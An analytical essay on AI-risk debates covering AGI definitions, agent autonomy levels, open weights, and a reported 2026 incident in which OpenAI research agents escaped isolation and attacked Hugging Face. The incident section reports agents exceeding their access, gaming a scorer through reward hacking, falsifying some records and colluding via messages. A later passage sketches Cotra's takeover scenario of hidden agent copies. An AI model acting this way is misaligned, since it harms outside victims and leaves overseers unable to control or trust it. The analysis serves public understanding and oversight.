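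### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms by regularly sending one group news about extinction for several months and another group news about something else. Each person would then divide a fixed sum among charities that work on present harms, charities that work on catastrophic risks, and causes unrelated to AI. If the first group gave less than the second to the present-harm charities, the distraction claim would be right about individuals. It would be wrong if the extra money for catastrophic risks came from the unrelated causes instead.

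A study of the press should count daily stories about bias, surveillance, copyright and pollution in the same newspapers from 2022 to 2026. The extinction statement of May 2023 and Coxon's resignation in September 2026 each produced a surge of coverage. If the number of other stories fell below its usual level in the following weeks, that would suggest that editors had replaced them. Researchers would have to exclude weeks with another big AI story, such as a major product launch.

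A study of funding would need records of grants from governments and foundations, including applications they rejected. It could compare funders that began to support work on extinction after 2023 with similar funders that did not. If only the first group then cut its spending on present harms, the work on extinction probably displaced that spending.

American states offer the best test of whether legislators are distracted, because there are 50 and only some have considered bills on catastrophic risk. Researchers could compare how many bills on discrimination, deepfakes and data centres passed in those states and in similar states that had not, before and after catastrophic risk came up. They should also count hours of committee hearings, since a bill can fail for lack of time to discuss it. At the federal level, researchers could start by sorting Hung and colleagues' 684 documents by date.

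## Are the feared systems real enough to study and regulate?

Critics of the extinction framing also argue that researchers cannot study or fix a machine that does not exist. Mitchell adds that the industry cannot define the machine it is trying to build. But in 2025 she and Luccioni warned about a kind of AI agent that developers could already build. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, where both had worked on that warning.

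### Mitchell's objection to "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Mitchell told the Financial Times in June 2025 that AGI was "vibes and snake oil", according to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*. She said neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a clear meaning in AI, so technologists can do whatever they like and call it progress towards AGI.

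She had made the case at greater length with 15 co-authors. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Bad science: researchers make claims too vague for any experiment to refute.
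- Presumed neutrality: they treat a choice about what is worth building as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck determines which goals they adopt.
- Generality debt: they put off deciding what a system is for, because it is supposed to do everything.
- Exclusion: they leave out affected communities and experts from other fields.

OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But it reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

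Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. They admit they cannot rule out that the field just needs a better definition of AGI. But they think people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also expect the word to attract hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a single goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and almost any company could claim to be pursuing it already.

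### Whether a vague term makes the danger vague

Mitchell's criticism does weaken some claims about danger. Two people who predict AGI by 2030 may be expecting different machines, so nobody could say afterwards which was right. A law that applied only to AGI would also be hard to enforce, because a company could deny that its system qualified.

A machine can do great damage without meeting any definition of AGI. In 1980, computers that were primitive by today's standards raised a false missile alarm that sent American bomber crews rushing to their stations.

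The more careful warnings about AI do not rely on calling a system intelligent either. Christiano's definition of an AI takeover and the European code of practice's account of loss of control both depend on whether people can still stop a system. An engineer can test whether a system obeys a shutdown command without deciding whether it is intelligent. The paper's argument for specific language is therefore a good reason to describe the danger more precisely, but not a reason to ignore it.

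### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell and Luccioni took this more specific approach with Avijit Ghosh and Giada Pistilli in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its circumstances when what will happen next is uncertain. They doubt that such software has agency in the philosophical sense, because it isn't known to have beliefs or desires. Instead, they rank it by how much control people give up. The examples in the table are invented.

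| Level | What the model determines | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Drafts a reply for someone to read |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | What happens on each path | Sends a complaint to one department or another |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out | Chooses the dates for a calendar search |
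| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Keeps searching and writing until it has arranged a meeting |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes a program to open a calendar it had no tool for |

The researchers then considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and sustainability, and asked how greater autonomy would affect each. Some risks, such as bias, come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy. In other cases the benefits and risks grow together. A more autonomous agent can save people more work, but it is also more likely to replace them, and its mistakes can be harder to trace.

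Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to privacy, security and safety increase with an agent's autonomy. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a breach they did not foresee. Steps that look safe separately can also combine into something harmful. The researchers compare this to instrumental convergence, which is part of the case for taking extinction seriously.

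"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", a paper from Hugging Face, finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It recommends that developers adopt a common scale of agent autonomy, build reliable ways to override an agent, and develop ways to verify that it stays within its limits. It also recommends that people always keep some control over AGI if anybody develops it.

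The paper's evidence comes from earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, so the link between autonomy and risk is argued rather than measured. The boundary of the fifth level is also unclear. Its table puts any model that writes and runs new code at that level, which would rule out many programming assistants that software engineers now use every day. Elsewhere the researchers object only to agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints". This narrower definition is more practical, but it depends on the constraints working.

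### How close this comes to safety research

Someone who fears a takeover could have written much of this. Both groups want people to be able to stop a system and worry that it will get around its restrictions. A central aim of safety research is to verify that an agent cannot override human limits.

The two groups still differ on how far the danger could go. The four researchers give no probability of catastrophe and do not describe software taking control of the world. They list loss of control alongside unfair treatment, emotional dependence on chatbots and carbon emissions, although they call the risks to human life particularly concerning. They also propose a simpler remedy, which is not to build the most autonomous systems. Many alignment researchers expect companies to build them anyway and are trying to make them safe.

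A company could follow the paper's advice and still lose control if its agents got past the constraints, as OpenAI's agents did the following year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had given many of the agents in this training no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first messaged others on 12 May, and the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

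OpenAI then missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. In early July the security team found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The team's repair of the service also erased the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed testing within days.

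ExploitGym tests how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. By 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate, and on 11 July they began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company counted more than 17,000 actions over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

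Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had traced the attack only after an alert on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

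Even then, OpenAI was slow to stop the models. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last active copy on 29 July, 64 days after the internal team's first observations.

### What the agents were trying to do

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to produce correct answers within about four hours. But in their logged reasoning, the agents assumed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that explained why they joined the attack said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the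 answers to the test.

The scorer did not make that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack did not improve their results.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the training of the model mainly responsible had rewarded some complex forms of cheating. It calls this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend.

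The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the records examined, though the changes were small and easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent sent it a message saying "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents' logs are useful evidence of how they reached their decisions, but do not show that the software felt guilt or loyalty.

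The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July. They relied on data that OpenAI supplied, and analysed much of it with AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says this left out nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators took no fee. They did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so what is known about them depends heavily on OpenAI's own account.

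### A company's mistakes or a loss of control

Delangue blames the people who built the system. "Engineers can make mistakes sometimes," he told CBS News when asked whether developers had lost control of their models. He had already complained that people imagine human motives in software. Adrien Carreira, one of his employees, similarly said of the attack that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", in comments to Fortune.

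Delangue does not think this excuses OpenAI. GZH's *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade por ciberataque* (2026) reports that he ruled out legal action but wanted a way to hold companies responsible. He also wants the law to require developers to disclose attacks by their agents. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for the details of the attack, so that others could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

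Other critics object more strongly to the language people use about the attack. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration, made sacrifices and died. She thinks this presents OpenAI's negligence as science fiction. Nguyen and colleagues make a legal version of the argument, that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved help the company present a series of management failures as an unforeseeable accident. A Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are now investigating, so the wording could affect who pays.

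They are right that OpenAI is responsible. It set up the test, left its main monitoring system off and resumed work after a serious breach. But its negligence does not show that the agents were harmless or easy to control, and researchers still need to know how the breach happened.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. OpenAI's tests partly support this. The company found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT also made its models over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test. OpenAI may therefore have had the means to control the agents, but they got around their isolation again after the July repair, and the company did not know for a week that they had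 attacked another company.

Safety researchers find this alarming for different reasons. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) predicts that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. These copies could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. If people kept handing work over to them, the copies could end up controlling the company, and later perhaps the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

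This was her opinion, not a finding of the investigation. Her figure of 50 per cent has no defined scale, since nobody knows how many steps lead to a takeover or how hard each would be. The July agents relied on OpenAI's computers, and she accepts that they were not trying very hard to hide or plan for the long term. Her strongest point is that future agents might hide better, in which case people might not get another clear warning.

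One reader of her essay asked why OpenAI had not simply cut off internet access. That would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not work for most products that companies want to sell, because agents are useful mainly for their ability to act on other systems.

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. The admission is damaging, but it also suits OpenAI, which would prefer investigators to focus on a new kind of technology rather than on the alerts the company ignored.

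The two interpretations lead to some of the same policies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times in *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) that AI is just a product, and that governments can pause its release until they are reasonably sure it is safe. He fears systems that would harm people to preserve themselves, but he would treat AI companies much like makers of aircraft or medicines.

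There is little record of how Mitchell or Luccioni reacted. Their 2025 paper fits parts of both interpretations, because they warned that agents could escape human control and attributed this to developers' choices.

### Evidence that could change people's minds

The attack refutes the claim that researchers have nothing to study, because real agents acted without permission and investigators could identify some of the causes. OpenAI has since required monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Legislators could require similar measures elsewhere without defining AGI.

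The agents were pursuing test results, killed nobody and did not gain lasting control of anything, so their behavior does not show how AI could cause extinction. Findings about them may also be a poor guide to much more capable systems, so Luccioni's objection still applies to the most extreme forecasts.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A count of incidents cannot show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because companies are also running more of them and looking harder for problems. Better evidence will require more access, and METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This is close to Mitchell's 2024 proposal that researchers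 change part of a model's training data and see what happens.

A more useful experiment would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with the normal safeguards on and off. Another group of models would first receive training that rewards stopping when a task is impossible. If the break-ins disappeared with the safeguards on, and stayed rare as models became more capable, people who fear a takeover should worry less.

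The sceptics should become more worried if agents escaped despite those safeguards, or tried to keep themselves running when doing so didn't help with their assigned task. Either result would make it harder to blame the July attack only on precautions OpenAI neglected to take.

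## Do open weights lower or raise the risk of catastrophe?

Hugging Face's policy on openness depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Delangue believes the chance is close to zero, in which case publishing a model's weights mainly lets more people use and examine it and weakens a few companies' control of the technology. If the chance is substantial, publishing the wrong model could be a developer's worst mistake, because nobody can recall the copies. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the models responsible and found a last active copy six days later. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have shut down every copy.

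However, a high estimate of the risk does not show whether open weights raise or lower it. Someone can expect a catastrophe and think that secret development is the most likely cause, and the July attack came from a closed laboratory. But wrongly publishing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can do very little about one it has already published.

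### Marginal risk in one example

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none if the same instructions are in every library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose 25 authors include Jernite of Hugging Face, proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of its examples is software that automatically searches other programs for security flaws.

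| Step | Their answer for the automated search for flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws |
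| Evidence that open models add to the risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and improved models do not greatly change the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same method, they judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models had made these images much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find. The method can therefore produce an answer that supporters of openness dislike. They also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

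Their answer on cyberattacks is now out of date. In autumn 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a version of the Firefox browser and the later public changes to its code. According to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model identified security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack browsers without them. The attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. It worked on all six Firefox releases tested, took 12 to 48 hours to develop each time, and cost about $1,000. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw.

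This shows what the model can do, but not that criminals have done it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it. Lambert, who supports open models, had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, Anthropic's powerful model, in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals. A run of critical flaws in widely used software then came to light, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his opinion but said he was nervous about it. The flaws are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who search harder also report more of them.

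Marginal risk depends on which models are already available. Once GLM-5.3 is public, releasing another model of the same ability adds almost no risk. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless even as the total risk rises a long way. A government that used marginal risk to judge releases would also need to track total risk.

Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave AI takeover out of their analysis, so a finding that open models add little to the risk from hackers is not evidence about loss of control. They also say their method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, or weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

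### How open models helped after the July attack

The best single case for openness is Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion into its systems. Its security software, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first sent this material to leading closed models through the developers' services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

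The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and ran it on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and they didn't have to send the stolen passwords to an outside service.

The case is good evidence that closed services can fail defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that open weights reduce the total harm from attacks, because a single incident cannot show how often attackers use the same models. GLM-5.2 also helped only with the analysis, not with detecting the attack. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

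Delangue goes further, telling Turing Post that good security depends on equipping more defenders than attackers, and that keeping powerful models in a few hands leaves most defenders without them. He added that programmers repair open-source software much faster than closed software. Epoch's Firefox experiment complicates that comparison, because Firefox is open source and the model broke in by reading the published repairs before users had installed them. Repairing a flawed program also helps because its users want the new version, but an attacker with a dangerous model will keep the old one.

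Siméon Campos's organisation SaferAI takes the opposite view to Delangue. Papadatos, who works there, told The Next Web for its article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and most hospitals probably can't, but that is also a reason to give hospitals' suppliers good tools early.

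Closed developers can do that without publishing anything. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in the figure. The programme's drawback is that Anthropic chose who took part, and organisations it left out got no head start.

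### Research and competition

Open weights let outside researchers study the dangers that worry Bengio and Christiano, for example by examining how a model represents a plan to deceive. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, says some of its transparency research requires access to weights.

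But much of this research can use a model that is a year old, so it is a stronger reason to publish weights eventually than to publish them at once. Findings from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one, and researchers would then need access to the latest system, which its developer can grant privately.

Competition is harder to connect with catastrophe. Open models may make customers less dependent on the largest laboratories, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and suppliers of computing power, which all developers depend on. Competition can also raise the risk, because a laboratory with a close rival has less time to test its models. People who fear an AI takeover mostly want development to slow down, and open publication helps developers that are behind keep up.

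### What a developer gives up

A developer loses most of its control over misuse once the weights are public, as sexual deepfakes showed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can usually undo it with a little more training. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a group that Bengio chaired, reached the same conclusions. It acknowledged the benefits of open models, especially for researchers with little money, but warned that nobody can recall them and that people can use them without being monitored.

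Independent tests suggest that the safeguards on recent open models are poor even before anyone tampers with them. Irregular, a security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Irregular's result deserves more weight. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test of Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3, also found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

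Completing three attacks out of 13 is far from mastery. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, Irregular's reviewers found that GLM-5.3's memory of code from its training had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. A model that relies on remembering a program will do worse on one it has never seen.

Closed models carry risks too. Thieves can steal their weights, and their safeguards sometimes fail, though the owner can usually fix them.

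### A lead of a few months

The best closed models are ahead of the best open ones, but not by much.

| Who measured it | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Cyberattack skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

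AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short security tasks and a set of longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released in February. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model released the previous November. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to improve their performance.

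The figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The group's later estimate for cyberattacks, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, however, so the difference between their estimates may not reflect a real change in the gap.

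When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch's average gap of four months was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Supporters of openness argue that a short lag means secrecy achieves little. If a comparable open model will arrive within half a year anyway, a developer who withholds one gives up the benefits of publishing and delays the arrival of such a model only briefly. This fairly describes one developer's choice, but it does not work for all developers together, because the open model arrives only if somebody decides to publish it. Each developer can excuse publishing by saying that others will do it anyway,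 and laboratories give the same excuse for racing.

People worried about catastrophe see the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can run something similar without safeguards. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so an open model could match it between January and April 2027 if the lag stays between four and seven months.

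Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about that result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the newer model's median successful run cost only $168, which would not deter many criminals.

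A lag of four to seven months between closed and open models gives developers time to repair a browser, but it is too short for a hospital to replace its computers or for most parliaments to pass a law. The lag is less reassuring to people who fear an AI takeover, because preparation works best against dangers people can already see. A closed laboratory would have to notice that its model was trying to escape control, convince others of this, and find a remedy before similar models were on thousands of private machines.

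The lag may also disappear. Quartz reported that Delangue told CNBC in August that Chinese developers, who publish most of the best open models, could lead the whole field by the end of 2026 or 2027. If he is right, defenders will no longer get the most capable models first, and one assumption behind the 2024 finding of low risk will be false.

### Making a model safer before its release

Since users can remove safeguards that developers add at the end of training, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and AISI. Their software searched the training text for technical terms related to biological weapons, and a second program selected which flagged documents to discard. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text and compared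 them with models trained on the unfiltered text.

The filtered models performed much worse than the others on the dangerous subject and equally well on unrelated ones. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. The experiment is close to the one Mitchell recommended to the Senate in 2024.

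Filtering training data has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many as the models in the study, and a larger model may work out more of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than computing. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it. For loss of control, there may be no text to remove, because a model can learn to cheat from the rewards it receives in training.

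Other researchers have tried to train models to resist later tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi and colleagues then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. A developer who relies on such a safeguard needs it to withstand every attack that people devise after the release.

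### Measurements that would help

The most useful test before a release is to make the model as dangerous as possible and compare it with what people already have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be better at biology and cyberattacks, as a criminal might. They found that it remained weaker than the company's best closed model of the time and added little to what existing open models could do. An outside body should repeat such tests, because a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to try too hard.

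Evidence from real attacks would be better still. Investigators could record which model the attackers used, whether it was open, whether a closed service had already refused them, and how often open models helped the victims. If most serious attackers used open models and most defenders could have managed with closed ones, the case for withholding weights would be strong. The opposite pattern would support Delangue. These records will be incomplete, because victims can't always identify the model used against them. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its own attacker used an open or a closed one.

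Neither kind of measurement can settle whether open weights make an AI takeover more or less likely. Researchers could come closer by letting copies of an open model try to spread to other computers in a sealed test network, and checking whether defenders with equally capable models could find and remove every copy. If defenders usually failed, publishing more capable models would be very hard to justify.

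### Where supporters would stop

Meta, for years the leading American publisher of open models, says in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it will not release a model that significantly helps someone bring about certain catastrophes. One is an automated attack that takes over a fully updated, well-protected company network from start to finish. The AISI results come close to that description, although the simulated network lacked some of the protections Meta has in mind.

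Z.ai has shown some caution, though it has not named a level. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to find obvious problems but much too little to repair the world's software.

Delangue does not appear to have named a level of danger above which he would oppose release. He told Turing Post that the greater danger is a powerful model that leaks, or that belongs to a few people with bad intentions while everybody else has nothing like it. By that reasoning, a more dangerous model is an even better candidate for release, so it is hard to see where he would stop. His interviewer had asked about biological weapons as well as deepfakes, and he answered with cybersecurity, which suits his argument best because a company can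 repair its software within days of an attack. Immunizing a population against a new virus takes much longer, so a supporter of open weights needs a separate answer, and probably a stricter limit, for models that could help someone make one.
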